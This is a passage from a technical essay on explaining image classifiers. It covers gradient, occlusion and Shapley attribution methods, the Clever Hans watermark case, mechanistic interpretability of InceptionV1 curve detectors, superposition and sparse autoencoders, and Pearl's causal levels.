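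Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity: an explanation must match the model for inputs close to the one being explained. This partly answers Rudin's dilemma. A simple model that matches the network near one photograph can't replace the network, because the next photograph needs a new explanation. Developers can also measure how badly the simple model fits nearby inputs and show users the result. The answer is only partial because somebody has to decide which altered versions of a photograph count as "nearby".

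Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) add in *Grad-CAM* that explaining a network after training does not reduce its accuracy. An earlier heatmap method, CAM, worked only for networks with a particular final stage. Adapting VGG-16 to CAM meant changing and retraining the network, which raised its ImageNet error rate from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM produces heatmaps for the original network.

### The plain gradient and where it fails

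The simplest heatmap reuses backpropagation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, kept the weights fixed and computed how the score of a class changes with each pixel. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network's score S is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image I₀:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

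The heatmap shows the size of w at each pixel, using the largest of the three color values. Computing it takes a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to locate objects in a 2013 ImageNet contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned only from image labels, without being told where the objects were.

A gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, which can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributed. The cow and camel classifier gives a cow on grass a 99.4% probability of "cow". The probability curve is almost flat there, and its gradient with respect to the background is only 0.017. If that gradient stayed constant, switching from grass to sand (from +1 to −1) would lower the probability by 3.4 percentage points, but the switch actually lowers it by 67 points. Simonyan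 and colleagues avoid this problem by using the score instead of the probability, but the outputs of neurons inside the network can flatten out in the same way.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the smallest example, a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A network with a single input, x, can use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to produce an output that is 0 at x = 0, rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, so the plain gradient method assigns no importance to x, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

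### Integrated gradients

Their remedy is to add up the gradients along the way. The user chooses a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any evidence, usually a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and averages the gradient over that line. The share of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

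Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method with axioms, because they found no experiment that could tell a bad explanation method from a badly behaved network or from a side effect of altering the images. Integrated gradients satisfies all of the following:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero share. |
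| Sensitivity (b) | A feature on which the output never depends gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same shares. |
| Completeness | The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′). |
| Linearity | The shares for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sums of their shares. |
| Symmetry | Two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal shares. |

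The plain gradient fails sensitivity (a). According to a theorem from economics, the only methods that always satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, completeness and linearity are those that add up gradients along some path from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among single paths, only the straight line also preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives other sets of axioms that only this straight-line method satisfies.

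The axioms leave the choice of baseline open, and that choice can greatly change the heatmap. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so it gets no share. If a network recognizes an animal by its black coat, the darkest parts of the coat will be missing from the heatmap.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues found that several pixel-level methods produced almost the same picture whichever class the user asked about. This is also Rudin's complaint about the husky and the flute. Grad-CAM instead uses the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to larger patterns but their outputs still have positions. Let Aᵏ be the grid of outputs from filter k, Z the number of cells in the grid and y the score of the class. The method averages the gradient over the grid to get one weight per filter and then adds up the weighted grids:

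αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose one filter responds to horns and has a weight of 0.5 for "cow", while another responds to sand and has a weight of −0.3. A cell where the horn filter outputs 4 and the sand filter outputs 0 gets a value of 2. A cell where the sand filter outputs 5 and the horn filter outputs 0 gets −1.5, which ReLU replaces with zero. The sand is therefore missing from the map for "cow", even though it lowers the score. Selvaraju and colleagues compute a second map with the signs of the gradients reversed to show such regions.

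Grad-CAM's maps change with the answer being explained. One system answered questions about a photograph of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap. For the answer "red", Grad-CAM highlighted the lower part of the hydrant, and for "yellow" it highlighted the cap. The maps have low resolution, however, because the grid for VGG-16 has only 14 by 14 cells.

Grad-CAM also helped repair a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures the same, and retrained the network, which then reached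 90%.

### Hiding parts of the image

Other methods need no gradients, so they also work on a network whose owner reveals only its outputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) groups many later methods as variations on this idea. The methods differ in which parts they hide, what they replace them with and how they summarize the results.

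LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighboring pixels. It then grays out random combinations of them, runs the network f on each altered image z, and fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimizing

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels are visible, and π(z) gives more weight to altered images that resemble the original. The linear model may use only a few superpixels, for example ten, and these form the explanation. For one photograph that included an acoustic guitar, Google's Inception network assigned a probability of 32% to "electric guitar" and 24% to "acoustic guitar". The superpixels that LIME selected for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. LIME can't explain every classifier this way. If a network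 labels sepia photographs as "retro", hiding patches won't reveal the reason, because the sepia color covers the whole image.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. When it mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. After seeing the explanations, 25 of 27 graduate students named snow as a possible cue, up from 12 before.

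Ribeiro and colleagues chose the weights π(z) by judgment. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived them from game theory instead. Their method, SHAP, treats the parts of an image as players who jointly produce the output and gives each its Shapley value, the average change in the output when that part joins the parts already visible:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

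M is the number of parts, f(S) is the output when only the parts in S are visible, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out part i. In the cow and camel classifier, hiding a cue can mean averaging the output over its two values. With both cues hidden, the probability of "cow" is 50%. For the cow on the beach, revealing the shape adds 16 percentage points and revealing the sand subtracts 34, which gives the classifier's actual output of 32%.

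Lundberg and Lee consider all methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, absent parts get zero, and a part's share never falls when the model changes in a way that makes the part matter at least as much in every combination. They also showed that LIME's regression yields these values if it uses the weights

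π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where s is the number of visible parts and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose them. With ten parts, an image with one visible part or one hidden part has a weight of 0.1, while an image with five visible parts has a weight of 0.0014. An exact calculation for 50 superpixels would need about 10¹⁵ altered images, so in practice SHAP uses a sample.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation both have uniqueness proofs, but they can give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the first number is the smaller one, so integrated gradients credits it with the whole output of 1. The Shapley calculation credits each number with ½, because it averages over both orders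 of changing them, and the output rises only at the second change. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. The proofs show that each method follows from its axioms, but users have to decide which axioms fit their question.

RISE avoids superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate random grids of ones and zeros, enlarge them into masks with soft edges and multiply the image by each mask. The importance of a pixel λ is the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

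S(λ) ≈ 1/(E[M] × N) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

N is the number of masks, E[M] is the average mask value and ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel. In a photograph of several sheep, a ResNet-50 network also detected a cow. RISE traced the "cow" to the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. RISE needs only inputs and outputs, so it can also be useful for systems that locate objects. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for such systems, includes it.

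All these methods run the network on images unlike any it saw in training. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. So if hiding a patch lowers the output, the cause may be the added gray shape rather than the missing content.

### Concepts, counterfactuals and written reasons

A heatmap over a sandy beach doesn't show whether the sand's color or its texture mattered. TCAV, introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), asks about a concept that the user defines with example pictures after training. To test whether "sand" matters for "camel", a user collects pictures of sand and random other pictures and runs them through the network up to some layer. A linear classifier then separates the two sets of activations, and the direction v perpendicular to its boundary represents "sand". For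 each camel photograph, the method calculates whether the score would rise if the activations a moved slightly in that direction:

TCAV score = share of camel photographs for which (∂S/∂a)·v > 0

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives examples of questions TCAV can answer, such as whether the concept "human" mattered to a prediction, or whether "glass" mattered more than "paper". Unlike a concept bottleneck model, TCAV needs no concept labels during training. However, any set of pictures defines a direction, so a score is informative only when compared with scores from random sets.

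A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) gives the example of how an X-ray would have to look for the diagnosis to change from X to Y. For the cow on the beach, the change is to replace the sand with grass. Changing the cow's shape would only make "camel" more likely. Anyone can easily check such an explanation by running the network on the changed image.

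One way to find a counterfactual is to remove parts of the image. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) searches for a set of segments E whose removal from image I changes the predicted class c, so that C(I \ E) ≠ c, while removing only some of them does not. In one image, removing such a set changed the class from "warplane" to "wing". *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) instead copies in a region from an image of the other class, such as another species of bird.

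The smallest change that reverses an ordinary network's answer can be too faint for people to see, so the result may look exactly like the original. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep the changes realistic and visible for any ImageNet classifier. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets users switch named concepts on and off, and the generator changes only the relevant parts of the image. However, some of the visible changes may come from what the generator learned about realistic pictures rather than from what the classifier uses.

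A vision-language model can give its reasons in words. Asked why a picture shows a camel, it might write that the animal has a hump and is standing in a desert. A sentence can express things that a heatmap can't, such as a number or something missing from the picture. But the model generates its reasons like any other text, so it may be repeating plausible reasons that people have written for calling an animal a camel. Petsiuk and colleagues distinguish explanations that draw on the model's own decision process from justifications by models trained on reasons that people wrote. A vision-language model's reasons may be of either kind. They can influence its answer only if the model writes them first, because each new word depends on the earlier ones.

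### The horse classifier and the source tag

The strongest evidence for post hoc explanation comes from a classifier flaw that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear model to statistics about small image patches. The two performed about equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6 for the deep network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier.

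Lapuschkin and colleagues made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The method starts with the output score and distributes it backward, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. If neuron j has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The pixels' relevances add up to the score.

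The heatmap highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag, for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the dataset's creators had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures often had a copyright watermark. Researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing the tags.

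Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized a horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labeled it a horse. These interventions are stronger evidence than the heatmap, but the researchers needed the heatmap to know what to edit. Sundararajan and colleagues had criticized LRP, the method that produced the heatmap, for violating implementation invariance, so a method can violate an axiom and still help researchers find a real flaw.

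The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, not a deep network. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that its design made it easy to use cues in a fixed part of the picture, and that the deep network benefited from the larger and more varied ImageNet. But the deep network also treated smooth blue strips at the edges of pictures as evidence for "aeroplane". Pictures of aeroplanes often had these strips because the researchers had made pictures square by repeating the border pixels to fill the empty space. They missed this flaw when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, but found it with SpRAy, a method that shrinks the heatmaps to 20 by 20 cells and groups similar ones. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the score for "aeroplane", although the network still relied mainly on the aircraft. In the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses, SpRAy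 found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles, the tag in portrait pictures, and the tag in landscape pictures.

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later found the tag effect in the same dataset, with heatmaps that highlighted both the watermark and the rider.

Researchers use the name *Clever Hans* for models that are right for the wrong reason, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), used methods based on LRP and found that such effects are widespread in networks that learn without labels, including foundation models. heise online's news report on the study, *Smart Hans effect*, lists false diagnoses among the dangers, along with false recalls where factories use such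 networks to look for anomalies. The study's researchers recommend correcting the foundation model itself so that every system built on it benefits.

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) report in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* that explanations of small, specialized vision models also often reveal reliance on spurious correlations. They use a large vision-language model to align the small model with human experts' knowledge of the task.

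## The view that a network's internal parts can be read

A heatmap marks the pixels that mattered to a decision but doesn't show what the network computed from them. The researcher Chris Olah and others hold that people can recover that computation from the network itself, and research that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability. Olah compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled program, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). A compiled program consists of machine instructions without the names and comments its programmers wrote, so an engineer has to work out what each variable stores and what the instructions do with it. In a network, the activations correspond to the variables and the weights to the instructions.

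In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims they called speculative. The first is that a network consists of features that people can understand, each of which is a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, sometimes just one neuron. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, small parts of the network that people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Most of their examples come from InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

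If the first two claims hold, people can understand a network piece by piece even when it is too large to understand all at once. They can also test their explanation of each piece, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights.

### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization produces an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. It uses backpropagation but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. Starting from random noise, it repeats the step

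x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where x is the image, a is the neuron's activation and η is the step size. For a neuron in the first layer, which computes a weighted sum of pixels, the strongest image of a given overall contrast is simply the pattern of its weights. For a neuron that responds to dog heads, Olah and colleagues got a picture with impossible geometry that was nevertheless informative about what activates it.

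Olah and colleagues regard a picture optimized to activate a neuron as causal evidence, since everything in it is there because it raised the activation. However, Zhou, Luo and colleagues point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that pure optimization can produce high-frequency noise. Researchers therefore add penalties that favor smoother or more natural images, but these also affect what the picture looks like. The picture also shows only the extreme of the neuron's range, so researchers look at real photographs that activate the neuron to different degrees to see how it behaves in practice.

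Doing this by eye for thousands of neurons takes too long. Network Dissection automates the comparison with a collection of images in which people have outlined and labeled objects, parts, materials and colors. It marks the regions where a neuron is strongly active and finds the label whose regions overlap most with them. The measure is intersection over union:

IoU = (area where both occur) / (area where at least one occurs)

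CLIP-Dissect avoids the hand labeling by using CLIP to estimate how well each word on a list fits each image. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), both methods are versions of one search, which looks for the concept c in a list C that is most similar to the neuron f on a set of test images:

ĉ = argmax over c in C of sim(f, c)

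How closely a neuron appears to match a concept depends heavily on the similarity measure. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a concept occurs in 0.1% of images, and a neuron is active on 5% of all images, including 90% of those with the concept. The two agree on 95.1% of images, but nearly all of this agreement comes from images where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. Their IoU is only 0.018, because 98% of the images that activate the neuron don't show the concept.

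Yan and colleagues also proved how far the chosen label can fall short of the best one on the list. If the measure is the share of n images on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability 1 − δ the gap is at most

2 × √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 5%, the bound is 4.6 percentage points. For IoU, only images where the neuron is active or the concept occurs count toward n. In the simulation with the rare concept, that leaves about 500 of the 10,000 images, and the bound rises to 0.21, more than ten times the IoU. The proof also doesn't help if the right concept is missing from the list. Yan and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia detector with a neuron labeled "lung opacity" that actually responds to markings specific to one hospital.

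### Switching parts off and replacing activations

A correct label shows what activates a neuron but not whether the rest of the network uses that neuron's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes research in this field as a cycle of three steps: divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it by intervening on the network. When a test fails, researchers revise the hypothesis or the division and start again.

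Two common interventions are ablation and activation replacement, also called activation patching. Ablation switches off a part of the network, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Activation replacement copies in the value the part had on another image. Suppose someone claims that a neuron detects humps and that the network uses it to recognize camels. If the claim is right, switching the neuron off should lower the "camel" score for a photograph of a camel. Copying its activation from that photograph into a run on a photograph of a cow should raise the cow photograph's "camel" score.

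An ablation that barely changes the network's output doesn't prove that the removed part was unused. In language models, *The Hydra Effect* found that when researchers switched off one layer, later layers partly compensated for the loss. An ablation that does change the output can also mislead, because removing a neuron with several functions disrupts all of them.

Researchers can also remove connections to find the smallest part of a network that can still do a given job. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* did this for the output units for image categories. Keeping a median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well the reduced circuit can stand in for the original. This supports the hope that circuits are small. But the score often rose when connections were removed, to a median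 peak of 188% of the full network's score with 13.3% of the connections left. The researchers suspect that the full network has competing pathways that interfere with one another. If so, a circuit that works well in isolation leaves out part of what happens in the full network. The circuits for different categories shared from less than 1% to more than 99% of their connections, so only some categories can be studied separately.

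### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough study of a few neurons in a vision network is *Curve Detectors* (2020), which examines ten neurons that respond to curves. They are in a layer called mixed3b, and each prefers curves in a different orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues chose them as a test case for skeptics because curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which most researchers agree that networks detect, and because anyone can draw artificial curves to test the neurons with. The network learned to detect curves even though it was trained only to sort photographs into categories.

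Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded the method for producing varied images. The photographs that activated the neurons most also contained curves. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 3b:379 showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues checked by tracing its activation back to the neurons in the previous layer, and found that the contributions came from the curved outlines.

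Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated 3b:379. The categories were curves in the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves in a different orientation, and images without curves. Strong activations matched the first category well, but the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. When the researchers weighted images by how much they contributed to the neuron's average activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. They attributed the rest to labeling mistakes and misfires on noisy images, and tracing the activations did reveal subtle curves in many images that Cammarata had labeled as something else. That explanation is plausible, but the 55% figure alone would also fit a neuron with a weak second function.

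Artificial images gave clearer results. Simple drawings of curves raised the neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs. When the researchers rotated a curve, one neuron's activation fell as the next neuron's rose. Changes in color and brightness made little difference. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change an activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons respond to curves much less consistently than the name "curve detector" suggests.

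The weights show how the network builds these neurons from simpler curve detectors in the layer before 3b. A 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, links each simpler detector to a neuron in 3b. When the two neurons prefer the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found large positive weights in the shape of the curve, surrounded by weights that were negative or close to zero. When the orientations were opposite, the weights along the curve were negative. A neuron in 3b therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at the positions they would occupy in a longer curve.

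A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose five positions along the curve have a weight of 2, the others have a weight of 0, and the neuron's constant is −6. If a full curve gives the earlier detector an activation of 1 at all five positions, the result is 5 × 2 − 6 = 4. If a straight line matches the curve at only two positions, the result is 2 × 2 − 6 = −2, which ReLU replaces with zero.

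The strongest evidence is that Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) could rebuild the circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, they set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how curve detection works. Its neurons responded to artificial curves of many radii and orientations roughly as the originals did. A vague or mistaken account would probably not have produced a working copy. The test covers only artificial curves, though, and Olah and colleagues say they don't know what many of the smaller weights in the original do.

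Other networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, also contain curve detectors, as do networks trained to recognize places instead of objects. Olah and colleagues call this evidence for their third claim anecdotal, because they had compared only a few simple features.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months. They argue that a full study is rarely necessary, because feature visualization and a few photographs had revealed the neurons' main function at first glance.

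### Superposition: more features than neurons

Many neurons have more than one function. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

A circuit for cars suggests where these neurons come from. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

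Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in very small networks. Each network compresses a list of features x into fewer neurons and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature. For example, a network might have three features to store, two neurons whose values may be negative, and constants b equal to zero. It could give two features a neuron each, leaving no room for the third, or store all three as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying by Wᵀ reads each feature back by taking the dot product of the neurons' values with that feature's direction.

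| Active features | Values of the two neurons | Read back | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the other two read back as −0.5, and ReLU removes these errors. When two are active, both read back at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel out and the information is lost. Neither neuron has a single meaning, since the first responds to all three features and the second responds to two of them in opposite ways.

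How well this arrangement works depends on how often features are active. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active 5% of the time, independently of the others. The triangle then has an average squared error of 0.004. Giving two features their own neurons and always guessing the average for the third has an error of 0.048, about twelve times as much. If each feature is active 80% of the time, the triangle's error is 1.73, compared with 0.16 for separate neurons. Gradient descent should therefore tend to produce superposition when features are rare, as most objects and object parts are in photographs.

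Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two neurons on five features of unequal importance. When the features were frequently active, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. Networks without ReLU never stored more features than they had neurons.

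A space with n dimensions has only n directions that are all at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for far more features. Elhage and colleagues are careful about applying their results to real networks. They showed that superposition can happen and explained when it reduces the loss, but they chose the features themselves, and nobody has a list of the features in InceptionV1 or CLIP.

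### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is why neurons have several meanings, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. Elhage and colleagues also considered training networks without superposition. In their small networks, a penalty on the activations removed superposition but raised the loss, and they expected performance to suffer greatly in real networks. Finding the directions after training does not affect the network's performance.

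A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network trained to do this. It takes the activations h of one layer, turns them into a longer list of features f, and tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Each column of W_d is a feature's direction and has a fixed length, so that training can't lower the penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the directions.

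The triangle shows why the penalty is needed. The neurons' values (1, 0) equal the first direction alone, so f = (1, 0, 0) rebuilds them exactly. But f = (2, 1, 1) does too, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. Both descriptions have zero rebuilding error, but the penalty favors the first because its features add up to 1 instead of 4. The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the feature. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at f = (0.95, 0, 0). A larger λ gives descriptions with fewer active features but a bigger rebuilding error.

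The method rests on the assumption that few features are active at once. Its training objective has no term that rewards meaningful features. Researchers still have to work out what each feature stands for with the same tools they use for neurons.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the curve detectors. Some orientations had no specialized neuron among the ten in 3b, and the sparse autoencoder found additional curve detectors that filled such gaps. It also split a neuron in an earlier layer into separate features for brightness gradients in different directions, color contrast and complex edge patterns. It split another neuron, which responded to boundaries and especially to those with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector. The additional curve detectors are the more convincing result, because the earlier work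 had shown which features ought to exist before anyone looked for them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to language models with billions of weights by mid-2024. It also lists several ways sparse autoencoders fail. Some features never become active, and some are duplicates. One feature may split into several narrower ones, or a specific feature may take over cases that belong to a general one. Retraining from a different random start can produce different features. This last failure is the most serious for Olah's program, because a list of a network's parts should not depend on the random start of the tool that made it.

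### CLIP, DINO and why images are harder than text

Sparse autoencoders are used less in vision than in language, but there is some evidence of how much of a vision foundation model they capture. The concept bottleneck model DN-CBM, which gets its concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations, came within a point of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. DisParQ, which isn't a sparse autoencoder but also describes each image with a few learned parts, came even closer to DINOv2's accuracy than DN-CBM did to CLIP's. These results show that short descriptions can preserve what a classifier needs, but not that every item in a description has one meaning or that the original network computes with the same items.

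Working out what a feature means is harder for images than for text. Zhou and colleagues explain that a language model receives tokens from a fixed list, while a vision model receives continuous signals that mix several properties. If a feature in a language model is active on the word "camel" and few other words, a researcher has a good first guess at its meaning. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has no word attached to it, and it can contain a shade of brown, a hair texture, a curved edge and part of a hump, any of which could activate the feature.

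Researchers therefore depend on sets of example images, and each way of getting them has a bias. Two methods from 2025, PatchSAE (a sparse autoencoder for CLIP) and USAE, search a dataset for images that activate a feature. These images are realistic, but the dataset may contain few good examples, and a small change in the inclusion threshold can change which images are selected. Feature visualization produces images that activate the feature strongly but look unnatural.

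Zhou and colleagues propose a compromise. They look for the distribution of images that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a chosen average activation. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image x and s(x) is the feature's activation, the solution is

q(x) = p(x) × e^(β s(x)) / Z

where β sets how strongly the activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

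Suppose 90% of natural images don't activate a feature, 9% activate it at strength 1, and 1% at strength 3. Selecting every image that activates the feature gives a set with 90% weak examples, 10% strong ones and an average activation of 1.2. The formula reaches the same average with β = 1.39, but its set is 47% inactive, 19% weak and 34% strong. Strong examples, which are the most likely to show what the feature represents, are more than three times as common as in the first set. In a mathematical test with a known distribution, Zhou and colleagues found that the formula also stayed closer to the original distribution than a threshold did. At the highest activation they tested, the distance was 0.51 for the formula and 0.62 for the threshold, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

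For real images, they use a diffusion model and steer each generation step toward higher activation of the feature. They applied this to DINOv3, using features from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. The pictures are meant to look natural and activate the feature strongly. But as with counterfactual images, some of what they show may come from the generator. If the generator always draws camels on sand, a researcher can't tell from the picture whether the feature responds to the camel or the sand, and would have to change one without the other and measure the activation again.

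## The view that what is missing is causal structure

A complete, accurate map of a network's circuits might show that it detects grass and adds the result to the score for "cow", but grass would still be a bad reason to call something a cow. Judea Pearl, Bernhard Schölkopf and others therefore see the main fault in what networks learn. Training fits what occurs together in recorded images, which isn't enough to determine what would happen if somebody changed part of the scene. In Lipton's example, the only orange objects in the training images are basketballs, so a classifier that labels everything orange as a basketball would do well even on held-out images from the same source.

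### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. The cow on the beach can illustrate all three. Half the animals in the cow and camel photographs are cows, and the background matches the label 95% of the time.

Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. Among the photographs taken on sand, 5% show cows, so P(cow | sand) = 0.05, which we can find just by counting.

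An intervention sets a variable from outside. Suppose a photographer picks animals at random from equal numbers of cows and camels and leads each one onto sand. Moving an animal doesn't change its species, so half of the photographs show cows. Pearl writes this as P(cow | do(sand)) = 0.5, where "do" marks the variable the photographer set.

A counterfactual is about a single case whose outcome is already known. The classifier called this cow a camel. Would it have been right if the same cow had stood in a pasture? Answering this requires changing only the ground and keeping everything else about the case the same, such as the cow's posture and the light.

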